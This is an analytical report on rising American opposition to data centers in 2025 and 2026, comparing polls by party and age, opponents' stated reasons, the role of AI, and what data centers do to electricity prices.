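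In all six polls, strong opponents alone outnumber everyone who supports a local data center. Even if a developer won over everyone in the Gallup poll who was "somewhat" opposed, support would reach only 50%, just short of a majority.

Gallup's result also reflects more than a general dislike of nearby construction. In the same survey, Gallup asked a similarly worded question about a local nuclear power plant, and 53% were opposed, compared with 71% for data centers. The highest opposition to nuclear plants Gallup has recorded since 2001 is 63%.

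In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 40% of adults said they would sign a petition against a local project and 28% said they would contact an official. Fewer would actually do so, since telling a pollster takes much less effort, but if even a small fraction of the 28% came to a county meeting, they would fill the room.

Support for data centers may be less firm than opposition. Only 4% of adults in the Reuters/Ipsos poll strongly supported a data center in their community. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a POLITICO poll that asked how people would react if a local project raised their energy bills. An extra $10 a month cut support in half. At an extra $25 a month, 48% of those who had been open to a project said they would oppose it.

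Voters were also negative about data centers when the question included an argument for building them. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 54% said more data centers were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said they were important for national security and competition with China. On another question, 62% wanted local governments to be cautious about data centers, and 24% wanted governments to encourage them for the jobs and tax revenue.

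Greater use of AI might lead some people to support data centers. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 54% of people who use AI at least weekly favored building them, and Fox's pollster said that attitudes about AI's effectiveness and regulation "remain fluid". But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so their support may not come from using it. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% to 55%.

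Opposition to building data centers in the country as a whole is less intense than opposition to one nearby. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 24% of adults strongly opposed building nationally and 32% took neither side. In Verasight's poll, which had no middle option, slightly less than half of those against building more were strongly opposed. A good argument about jobs or competition with China could plausibly persuade many of the weaker opponents and undecided people on national policy. It would be less likely to persuade the 40% who strongly oppose a data center in their own community.

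## How opposition grew from 2025 to 2026, and how the parties differ

In March 2025, American voters supported building data centers across the country by 65% to 14%. By April 2026, they opposed it by about 53% to 36%. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports both results and covers three online polls of registered voters. Polls that repeat a question measure change much better than the Ipsos polls of June and October 2026, and the main ones all found growing opposition or worry.

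| Change Research question | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the US | 65% support, 14% oppose | 45% support, 42% oppose | 36% support, 53% oppose |
| In your local area | 51% support, 26% oppose | 36% support, 52% oppose | 25–26% support, 65% oppose |
| On property near your home | 37% support, 40% oppose | 23% support, 64% oppose | 17–18% support, 73–74% oppose |

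The December poll had 1,520 respondents and a margin of error of 2.7 points, and the April poll had 2,702 and a margin of 2 points. In April, Change Research also tested whether mentioning AI in the question affected the results. National opposition was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, and the local results barely differed. Such a wording change could explain only a few points of the 39-point rise.

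Early opposition had more to do with location. In March 2025, 26% opposed data centers in their area, 12 points more than opposed building them in general, so at least 12 of those 26 points came from people who did not oppose data centers in general. The gap was still 12 points in April 2026, but that was less than a fifth of local opposition, which had reached 65%. The share of people who opposed only local data centers apparently changed little over those 13 months, while opposition to building them in general nearly quadrupled.

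### What other pollsters found

Heatmap Pro, a data service run by the climate news site Heatmap, has asked registered voters four times whether they would support a data center near their home. Opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later, and strong support fell from 13% to 4%, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In between, opposition was 52% in February 2026, according to Heatmap, and 71% in May, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*.

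All of the growth was in strong opposition. Hi-tech.ua's *Record opposition* reports that it rose from 24% in the first poll to 37% in February. It then reached 55% in May and more than 60% in August. The share who were only somewhat opposed stayed between about 14% and 18% throughout. Some people may have moved straight to strong opposition, while others may have been somewhat opposed first and then been replaced in that group by new opponents.

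Embold Research, which conducts the Heatmap Pro polls, is an arm of Change Research, so the two companies' results are weaker confirmation of each other than results from unrelated pollsters would be. Any quirk in how the company finds respondents could affect both series. Three other pollsters asked about local data centers more than once and found smaller rises in opposition over shorter periods.

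In the POLITICO Poll, support for a data center within three miles of the respondent's home fell from 37% in January 2026 to 24% in July, while opposition rose from 28% to 41%, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), a post on the election site Electoral-vote.com. Opposition reached 50% in October, according to POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Rasmussen Reports found 52% of likely voters opposed in July and 57% in November, a rise only slightly larger than the four or so points that chance could produce.

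Two more series measure opinions related to data centers, but not support for building them. Kennedy reports that more Americans told Pew Research Center in August than in January that data centers are mostly bad in each of five areas:

- The environment: 54%, up from 39%
- Home energy costs: 50%, up from 38%
- Quality of life nearby: 49%, up from 30%
- Local jobs: 24%, up from 15%
- Local tax revenue: 21%, up from 12%

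The other series is about AI itself. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025 (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). The share who thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment rose from 33% to 47%.

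| Series | Latest sample | Repeated question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2,045 registered voters, recruited by text message | Oppose one near where you live | 42% to 75%, August 2025–August 2026 |
| POLITICO Poll | Americans | Oppose one within three miles of home | 28% to 50%, January–October 2026 |
| Annenberg | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | Oppose new ones in your area | 49% to 61%, February/March–June/July 2026 |
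| Rasmussen Reports | 1,045 likely voters, by phone and online | Oppose one in your community | 52% to 57%, July–November 2026 |
| Pew | 10,548 adults | Bad for quality of life nearby | 30% to 49%, January–August 2026 |
| AP-NORC | 3,424 adults, from a probability-based panel and opt-in panels | Highly concerned about AI's environmental impact | 41% to 53%, 2025–July 2026 |

The AP-NORC result does not necessarily conflict with Annenberg's finding that views of AI held steady. Annenberg asked about AI's overall effect on the country, and it first surveyed people in early 2026, when much of the environmental worry may already have developed.

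It is hard to tell whether the growth is slowing. In the Heatmap Pro polls, opposition rose 19 points between February and May but only four over the next three months. With more than 70% already opposed, it had less room to rise. In the POLITICO Poll, where opposition started much lower, growth sped up, from 13 points in the six months to July to another nine in the next three.

### New opinions or changed minds?

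Many Americans had no opinion about data centers when these series began. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) describes a December 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters for Navigator, a project that advises progressive groups on public opinion. Of those voters, 36% supported a data center in their community, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about new data centers.

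Change Research polled registered voters that same week and also found 36% support for a local data center, but with 52% opposed and only 12% undecided. Opposition was 20 points higher than in Navigator's poll, and the undecided share was 20 points lower. Perhaps Navigator made it easier to say "not sure", and many people who gave that answer would have chosen "oppose" if pressed. If so, some of the later growth in opposition came from people who were already leaning that way.

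But some of the increase must have come from people who had supported construction. In March 2025, 14% of voters opposed national construction and 21% took neither side. If all the undecided voters had become opponents by April 2026, and no opponent had changed their mind, opposition would have reached 35%. It was 53%, so at least 18 points must have come from former supporters.

The same calculation works for the other series. The last column of the table gives the smallest possible contribution from former supporters.

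| Series | Rise in opposition | Undecided at the start | Fall in support | Least that came from supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, national | 39 points | 21% | 29 points | 18 points |
| Change Research, local area | 39 points | 23% | 25–26 points | 16 points |
| Heatmap Pro | 33 points | 15% | At least 18 points | 18 points |
| POLITICO Poll, to July 2026 | 13 points | 35% | 13 points | 0 |
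| Annenberg | 12 points | 30% | 7 points | 0 |

So in the two series that began in 2025, somewhere around half of the rise, at a minimum, came from people switching sides. (This treats each series as if it followed the same people. The pollsters draw new samples, but the electorate does not change much in a year.)

The two series that began in 2026 don't settle the question. In the POLITICO Poll, 35% took neither side in both January and July, while support fell 13 points and opposition rose 13. That looks like supporters becoming opponents, but it could also be that some supporters became unsure while a similar number of unsure people became opponents.

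Some evidence points the other way. Global Strategy Group, which conducted the Navigator poll, polled voters again in April 2026 for Climate Power and found 35% in favor of a local data center, 44% opposed and 21% unsure. Support had barely moved since December, and opposition had grown by about as much as the share of unsure voters had shrunk. The two questions may not have been identical, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

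The Pew results also suggest that many of the new critics had no view before. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* reports that in January only 6% of adults thought data centers were mostly good for the quality of life nearby. Even if all of them had since come to call the effect bad, they would account for only six points of the 19-point rise in that answer. At least 13 points came from people who had said "neither" (17%) or "not sure" (22%), or who had not heard of data centers (about a quarter).

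These findings are consistent with each other if much of the early support was weak. In Heatmap Pro's first poll, 43% supported a nearby data center, but only 13% did so strongly. Someone who had barely heard of data centers might well have supported one because it sounded harmless. Many of the people who seem to have switched sides may therefore have had little opinion to change.

Opposition may have grown simply because more people have heard about data centers. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* reports that in January, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The Rainey Center, which thinks that education and binding commitments could win voters over, found that the share of respondents who were "very aware" of data center construction rose from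 37% in February to 45% in May.

The effect is probably small, though. In Pew's January survey, 25% had heard a lot about data centers, 50% a little and 25% nothing. By the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who had heard a lot was only six points higher. If each group had kept its January views, that shift would have raised the share calling data centers bad for energy costs by about two points, but the share rose by 12. Most of the rise must have come from views becoming more negative among people who had heard the same amount.

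### How the parties moved

Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that opposition grew in both parties between January and July 2026, but much faster among Democrats. In July, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

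Other polls found more Republican opposition. In April, Change Research found that 53% to 55% of Republicans and 73% to 76% of Democrats opposed a local data center, depending on the wording. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of Republicans, 69% of Democrats and 53% of independents opposed one. The October ABC News poll also found majorities of both parties opposed.

Republican opposition grew sharply in the Heatmap Pro polls. In February, opponents outnumbered supporters by eight points among Republicans in cities and suburbs, and by 20 points among rural Republicans. By August the margin among all Republicans was 43 points, an increase of at least 23 points in six months. The August margin was 65 points among independents and 75 among Democrats. The urban-rural gap among all voters had also mostly disappeared. Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026) reports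 that data centers were about as unpopular in urban areas as in rural ones, and only slightly less so in the suburbs.

Opposition to a data center nearby can therefore fairly be called bipartisan, and so can support for some policies. About 6 in 10 Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centers, according to the AP-NORC poll reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

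Republicans and Democrats differ over building data centers in the country as a whole. In Change Research's April poll, 47% to 52% of Republicans supported national construction, compared with 23% or 24% of Democrats. The NIMBY explanation fits Republicans best, because about half of them wanted the country to build data centers but slightly more than half did not want one in their own area.

Data centers are "polarizing" in the sense that the parties are far apart, and probably further apart than they were. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The POLITICO Poll found it growing, and Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), from the firm that conducted the July poll, also reports that support fell most among Democrats. But in the Change Research polls, the gap in national support was 23 points in December and somewhere between 23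 and 29 in April, so it may not have changed.

President Trump's voters have become less willing to live near a data center, even though he has promoted data centers. On many issues, one party's voters move toward a policy when the other party's voters reject it, but Republicans have not rallied to data centers as Democrats have turned against them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites an October CNBC poll in which 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data center within 10 miles of their home and 40% would oppose it. Among all Republicans and people who lean Republican, support was 24%.

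The gap between the parties may not have much room to grow, because 80% of Democrats in the CNBC poll already opposed a nearby data center and 4% supported one. If opposition keeps rising, most new opponents will have to be Republicans and independents, which would narrow the gap. It could still widen if Republicans began to follow their party's leaders on the issue. The public increasingly connects the issue with a party. In January, 38% of Americans in the POLITICO Poll thought Republicans were keener than Democrats to build data centers, and by October nearly half did.

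Moderate and conservative Democrats were much closer to Republicans than to liberal Democrats on whether data centers harm the environment. In Pew's January 2026 survey, 66% of liberal Democrats said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats and 31% of Republicans, according to Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues. Pew Research Center (2026) found a wider gap between Democrats and Republicans on the environment (19 points) than on home energy costs (11 points).

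### Younger and older Americans

Young adults are the most opposed age group in several of these surveys. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of people under 30 opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 57% of people 65 and older. The center points out that young people are usually more receptive to new technology than older people. Using AI regularly does not seem to make people more welcoming of data centers. Local opposition was 60% among both heavy and light users, and 64% among people who had not used AI in the past month.

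The age gap was wider in Pew's January survey, at least on environmental effects. Gramlich and colleagues report that 54% of adults under 30 thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment. That share fell steadily with age, to 26% among those 65 and older.

The AP-NORC polls suggest that part of this difference is recent. In 2025, 38% of adults under 30 were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, about the same as other age groups. A year later the share was 60%, the highest of any group. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so their 22-point rise accounts for only four or five points of the 12-point national increase. The share of older adults who were highly concerned must also have risen, by nine or 10 points on average.

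Young adults are also more likely to be Democrats, but that explains little of the age gap. Annenberg found a 15-point difference in opposition between the parties. If the share of Democrats were 20 points higher among people under 30 than among people over 65, and the share of Republicans 20 points lower, that difference would make the younger group only about three points more opposed (20% of 15). The actual gap between the age groups was 13 points.

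## The reasons people give for opposing data centers

Opponents of data centers talk mostly about the resources the centers use, especially electricity and water. However, researchers find that beliefs about electricity prices distinguish opponents from supporters less well than a general expectation that a data center would make the community a worse place to live. The evidence conflicts on how much of the opposition is about AI.

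### What opponents say

In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use. Water and energy were each named by 18%, and others mentioned things such as farmland or resources in general. Pollution, including noise, came up in 16% of answers. About a fifth of opponents, or 22% according to Fortune (2026), objected to effects on quality of life, such as traffic and population growth, and a similar share objected to costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections were about AI.

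These are percentages of opponents, not of all Americans. In March, 71% of adults opposed a local data center, so the 18% of opponents who named water were about 13% of all adults.

Quinnipiac University got much higher figures in its March poll by asking opponents whether each of three possible reasons was part of why they were opposed. Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026) reports that 72% said yes to electricity costs, 64% to water use and 41% to noise. That means about 42% of all adults opposed a data center at least partly because of water use, more than three times Gallup's figure.

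Most of that difference probably comes from the question format. People shown a list can choose reasons they agree with but would not have brought up. They can't choose reasons that aren't listed, and Quinnipiac's list left out AI, lost farmland and distrust of the developer. Gallup's open question avoids both problems, but people tend to answer it with only the first thing that comes to mind. Gallup also split electricity between two categories, counting energy use as a drain on resources and utility bills as a cost, so its 18% understates how many opponents were thinking about power.

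Two other pollsters, the POLITICO Poll and Verasight, asked all adults, not just opponents, about drawbacks. The POLITICO Poll figures come from *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Format | Electricity | Water | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, January | All adults | Biggest concern | 29% higher costs, 24% blackouts | – | 21% job losses |
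| Quinnipiac, March | Opponents | Yes or no to three reasons | 72% costs | 64% | 41% noise |
| Gallup, April | Opponents | Own words | 18% energy use | 18% | 16% pollution |
| Verasight, June | All adults | What would be on their mind | 59% energy or water prices | Included with energy | 50% environmental harm |

Electricity is the top concern, or tied for the top, in all four polls. The main exception is among the youngest adults. In the POLITICO Poll, 30% of people aged 18 to 24 cited job losses as a top concern, more than the share who cited electricity prices or blackouts, according to E&E News.

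Blue Rose Research and Climate Power showed about 3,000 people random pairs of concerns and asked which one in each pair was worse. This method shows which concerns matter most to people, unlike a list from which they can choose everything. People chose higher utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included them. They chose tech companies pressing local governments to give up public land or farmland in 60%, power outages in 59%, and air pollution from fossil fuels in only 51%.

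The ranking is clear, but the concerns are close together. Utility costs lost more than a third of their matchups, while a concern that nearly everyone thought was the worst would have won almost all of them. Two complaints about fairness each won 58% of their matchups: that data centers do not provide long-term jobs to make up for the workers AI replaces, and that officials often approve the centers without meaningful input from residents.

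Few people have only one reason. In a survey by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five factors it asked about had influenced their judgment to some degree. When opponents gave their reasons in their own words, those in both parties used "water" and "power" most. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to mention the environment, but otherwise the two parties used many of the same words.

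### Power bills or life in the community?

A Harvard study inferred people's reasons from their other beliefs instead of asking for them. Political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere designed the survey, which YouGov conducted with 1,000 Americans in November 2025. Respondents said how they expected a large local facility to affect quality of life, lasting jobs, growth, pollution and the price of electricity, and whether they would support or oppose four kinds of projects nearby.

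At that time opinion was fairly evenly divided, with about 40% in favor of a local data center and 32% opposed, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). The Salata Institute, the Harvard center that published the results, reports average support on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support):

- E-commerce warehouse: 0.61
- Automobile factory: 0.57
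- Data center: 0.51
- Petrochemical facility: 0.37

Two-thirds of people thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds also thought it would create long-term jobs.

Ansolabehere then looked at which of these beliefs went along with support. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But people who expect higher bills may also expect more pollution and a less pleasant town, which could explain part of the gap. When Ansolabehere accounted for people's views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the gap shrank by about half, to roughly 18 points.

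Expected quality of life had the strongest link to support for data centers, though accounts differ on the size of its lead. The Salata Institute calls it nearly three times as important as anything else in the survey, while Axios reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices.

This ranking shouldn't be taken too literally, partly because "quality of life" is a much broader idea than the price of electricity and can include noise, traffic, pollution and even jobs. Someone who says that a data center would make her town a worse place to live has also nearly said that she opposes it, which partly explains the strong link between the two answers. Opposition could also come first, if people who already dislike data centers for some other reason then say that one would lower their quality of life.

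Electricity prices have the opposite problem, because this kind of analysis can only link opposition to beliefs on which people differ, and just 8% of respondents thought a data center would lower prices. If every American expected higher bills, the analysis would show no link between that belief and opposition, even if bills were the main reason for it.

Even so, other polls offer some support for the finding. In Gallup's March survey, 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who did not. The gap was much smaller for worry about the availability and affordability of energy, at 73% and 65%. Pew Research Center asked about five effects of data centers in January and again in August 2026, and negative views rose most for the effect on quality of life nearby.

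The best evidence that energy bills matter comes from the January POLITICO Poll. Initially, 37% of adults supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed one. When asked what they would think if it raised their energy bills, support fell to 23% for an extra $5 a month and to 12% for an extra $50, Draeger reports.

Support fell 14 points when the question mentioned a $5 bill increase, and only 11 more when the increase was $50. If people were only weighing the increase against their budgets, we would expect most of the drop to come from the additional $45. Many may have objected on principle to paying anything toward a technology company's electricity, or the question may have reminded them of a drawback they had not been thinking about. By July, support in the same poll had dropped to 24% with no bill increase mentioned, about the same as with the $5 increase in January. Perhaps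 more people had come to assume that their bills would go up.

Mike Greenfield, who runs the polling firm Embold Research, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs", because people increasingly connect data centers with expensive power, "rightly or wrongly" (*Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*).

The POLITICO test and the Harvard study are more consistent than they seem, because both found large effects. A $5 increase lowered support by 14 points in the POLITICO test, and the Harvard analysis found an 18-point gap between people who expected lower bills and people who expected higher ones. The POLITICO test did not measure reactions to noise, traffic or a less attractive town, so it cannot show that bills matter more. The drop in support also came from people who were initially open to a data center, so it does little to explain why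 the other 28% were already against one.

Three ways of measuring opposition can each describe the same person correctly but make him look like three different kinds of opponent. A man might oppose a data center because he likes his town the way it is. If a pollster asks for his reasons, he might say "water", because that is what the local news has covered. If the pollster then asks him to imagine paying $5 more on his monthly bill, his answer doesn't change, because he was already opposed. In the Harvard analysis, he would be one of the people who expect a lower quality of life.

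People's stated reasons are a good guide to what they will raise at a public hearing, but less reliable for predicting what would satisfy them. Conditional survey questions show how people say they would respond to a single change when they are considering nothing else. Statistical analysis can uncover reasons people don't mention, but it cannot by itself prove that a belief caused their opposition.

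### Is it really about AI?

In April, Change Research tested whether people are objecting to AI by telling some voters that data centers power technologies such as AI and telling others only that the centers store information and process data. Mentioning AI lowered national support from 37% to 35% and raised opposition from 51% to 55%, but it barely changed opinions of a data center nearby.

If half of the 2,702 respondents saw each version, chance could produce a difference of about four points, so the effect on opposition is about the smallest the survey could detect. AI itself may still matter a lot even if adding the word "AI" has little effect, because many voters probably think of AI when they read "data center", so the two versions mean the same thing to them.

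The researcher Andy Masley also thinks that the opposition has little to do with AI. He reviewed several polls and concluded that the main cause is the local environmental and economic harm that people have heard about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. Local opposition rose 12 points in the Annenberg surveys while views of AI held steady, which fits his view. AI could still account for some of that rise if people who already disliked it were only now learning what data centers are for.

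The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared opinions of data centers with opinions of warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judge the other three on the pros and cons of the facility, but judge a data center by what they think of the AI industry. This is nearly the opposite of what Ansolabehere concluded from his own comparison, which was that people judge data centers the way they judge "other big industrial projects".

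Both may have been right at the time. Ansolabehere's survey is from November 2025, and the institute began its studies in June 2026. In between, data centers lost much more support than a general dislike of construction could explain. In the January POLITICO Poll, 37% supported a new data center and 36% supported a new power plant or other electric infrastructure. By August, Heatmap Pro found that Americans would rather have a coal plant nearby than a data center, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

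*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from that comparison that physical effects cannot be people's main objection to data centers, since coal plants pollute the air that their neighbors breathe. It suggests that people dislike and distrust AI, large technology companies, big money and new construction, and pick up complaints about water or noise afterward.

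The argument is weaker than it looks, because a coal plant produces electricity and a data center uses it. Someone worried mainly about high bills and blackouts has a good reason to prefer the coal plant, whatever she thinks of AI. But the essay is right that people cannot always identify why they oppose something. It quotes a calculation by the commentator Zac Hill that at most 41% of the opposition in Gallup's results has to do with AI, and that only 14% comes from negative views of AI itself. The essay rejects this kind of breakdown. Hill's figures may be a fair account of the reasons people give, but concern about AI may also influence some of the answers that don't mention it.

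Several polls seem to show a much larger effect of AI than the Change Research test did, but each changed more than one thing:

- In the POLITICO Poll, half of adults supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. When the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building them, support fell by 15 points among women and 12 among men. It fell by about 20 points among people who had voted for Kamala Harris. The new question added both Trump and AI, and much of the drop among Harris voters was probably because of Trump.
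- Davis, in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, reports that support among Republicans fell from 49% for an ordinary data center to 24% for one used for AI, in a February poll by Echelon Insights. But the list of questions he gives does not ask whether people would support an AI data center. It asks whether knowing that a data center trains AI models would make them more or less likely to support it. The 24% is probably the share who said "more likely". A supporter who said it made no difference would still be a supporter.
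- The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules. With safety guardrails attached, opposition fell to 38%, and 47% were in favor. The institute is an advocacy group that favors regulating AI.

The AI Policy Institute's result is the most interesting of the three, because safety rules for AI would do nothing about noise or water. If people cared only about local effects, such rules should not have changed their answers. But some of the 19-point drop in opposition may have occurred because people prefer any project that sounds responsible. Opposition in Climate Power's test was also 19 points lower when a data center ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels.

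AI is therefore probably part of the reason people oppose data centers, but there is little evidence that it is the largest part. It is also hard to separate from distrust of the companies involved. Only 27% of people in the Blue Rose Research and Climate Power study trusted tech companies "a lot" or "some" to do the right thing in developing AI. Someone who distrusts these companies could oppose a data center because of AI or because she doesn't believe the company's promises about her water supply, and she probably wouldn't distinguish between the two.

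### What raises support

Climate Power, a clean energy group with an interest in the result, asked people whether they would support or oppose an AI data center built near their community and powered primarily by a particular kind of energy. With wind or solar power, 53% supported it and 28% opposed it. With coal or natural gas, 31% supported it and 47% opposed it. Even conservatives preferred clean energy, supporting a data center by a margin of 19 points if it ran on wind or solar and six points if it ran on fossil fuels.

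The survey had more than 5,400 respondents, so the difference between the two versions is not due to chance. The level of support is less reliable. In the same survey, only 16% chose a statement supporting AI data centers close to where people live, including near their own community, while even the fossil fuel version got nearly twice that support. That general question offered different answers and emphasized homes nearby, which probably explains part of the gap. A developer who promised solar power should expect to do better than one who planned to burn gas, but should not count on 53% support.

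Promises about electricity costs also appeal to people. Echelon Insights asked 1,002 registered voters how their opinion of a data center would change if its developer made one of several commitments, including paying the full cost of its electricity and grid upgrades, putting back more water than it used, and not seeking special tax breaks. Davis reports that the favorable response rarely fell below 50% in any group. (A grant from the data center developer Stack Infrastructure helps pay for his column.) As with the question about AI, a voter could say a promise would improve her opinion of a data center and still oppose the project.

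People also have to believe developers' promises, and surveys usually don't test whether they do. Jasmine Sun, a writer quoted in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, talked to people about the deals developers offer. Whether she mentioned cooling systems that reuse water, millions in tax revenue or a thousand jobs, the typical answer was "I don't believe them." Many people also doubt that their opinion will matter. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports that 55% of voters think companies will build data centers whatever local communities say.

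Giving people more information costs less than changing the project, but it may do little to change their opinions. The Rainey Center calls education the most powerful tool for changing opinion, and read voters a statement about how modern data centers recycle water. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) tested the effect of information more rigorously, in a survey of 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. A random third also read that seven typical golf courses use that much water in a month. Another third read that 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter would use that much electricity.

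The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% of every group opposed a local data center. This is weaker evidence than it seems that educating people wouldn't reduce opposition, because the comparisons were not especially reassuring. Seven golf courses may sound modest, but the same sentence also compared the water to 17 Olympic swimming pools, and 100,000 homes is as many as a small city has.

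The figures that all respondents read may have affected opinion more than the comparisons did. A Change Research poll that week did not use this description, and 52% of its registered voters opposed a local data center while 12% were undecided. Clark and Halsey found more opposition even though more than a quarter of their respondents answered "not sure". The two surveys differed in other ways, but reading about millions of gallons of water may well have turned some people against data centers.

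## What data centers do to electricity bills, water and local budgets

Most studies find that data centers have so far had little effect on household electricity prices in the United States as a whole. The main exception is the PJM region, where they have added billions of dollars to the cost of power. Their effects on water, noise and air vary too much from site to site for a national average to be useful. State tax breaks for data centers have cost far more than lawmakers expected, though data centers also pay a lot in local taxes.

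### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center increases the costs that a utility has to recover from its customers, but it also pays part of them, so everyone else's bills can go up or down. The result depends mostly on three things:

- The cost of new lines, substations and power plants, and how much of it the data center pays.
- The price of generating capacity. In some regions, grid operators hold auctions in which the owners of power plants promise to be available in a future year. When expected demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for every customer, including households that use no more electricity than before.
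- The data center's share of fixed costs. Existing poles, wires and plants cost about the same however much electricity people use, so a large new customer can take over some of that cost from everyone else.

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on upgrades to serve a data center, and paying them off costs $50 million a year. The utility serves a million households, which together account for half of any cost or saving it spreads across its customers.

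| What the data center pays toward the upgrades | Effect on each household |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 more a year |
| $50 million a year | No change |
| $70 million a year | $10 less a year |

In the last case, the data center pays $20 million a year more than the upgrades cost. Households get half of that, or $10 each.

The data center also has to keep paying. If it closes after five years, or never opens, the other customers are back in the situation shown in the first row of the table, and they may have decades of payments left.

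Some evidence suggests that data centers can pay more than they cost. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026) is a research review written for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy with support from Google's charitable arm. It describes a study of hyperscale data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, which found that the centers either had no effect on other customers' rates or could produce a surplus. For a typical 100-megawatt center, the surplus was about $3.4 million in 2025. In the invented utility above, that would save each household $1.70 a year.

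Larger savings are possible where the grid has more spare capacity. The same study estimated that each gigawatt of new data centers could lower household bills by 1% to 2% at PG&E, a California utility whose grid runs at only 45% of its capacity on average. But Rivera Rivota and colleagues point out that households save only if the data centers pay for their own grid upgrades.

Regulators also have to pass the savings on to customers. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that some utilities combine new, higher costs with old, lower sales figures when they request rate increases. If a utility's costs rise by 10% and its sales by 20%, the cost of each unit of electricity falls by about 8%. But if the commission divides the new costs by the old sales, rates rise by 10%, and the utility keeps the difference until its next rate case.

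### What has happened to prices so far

From 2019 to 2024, the average price of household electricity in the United States rose about as fast as inflation. In 2025 it rose more than twice as fast, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Data centers were expanding quickly, so many people reasonably suspected a connection.

Most of the increase seems to have had other causes, including fuel prices, storms and the replacement of old equipment. In California, wildfire costs add about 4 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour. In Maine, repairs after the 2024 storms cost the average household customer of the state's largest utility about $20 a month. Neither state is a major center of the data center boom.

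Several research groups have tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices. Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that covers most of their work. The Georgia Tech result comes from *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the energy consultancy E3.

| Researchers | Period | Estimated effect of data centers |
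|---|---|---|
| Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania | 2020–2025 | Caused 4% of the increase in household prices and 15% of the increase in industrial prices |
| MIT | 2010–2024 | Raised household prices by 2.1% |
| Electric Power Research Institute | 2019–2024 | Lowered household prices by 4% as data center capacity doubled |
| Georgia Tech | After a county's first data center | Raised prices slightly, on average, in the counties studied |

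The Harvard and Pennsylvania figure of 4% is the share of the price increase due to data centers, not the amount by which they raised prices. If prices rose by 30% over those five years, data centers would have raised them by 1.2%, or $1.80 a month on a bill that started at $150.

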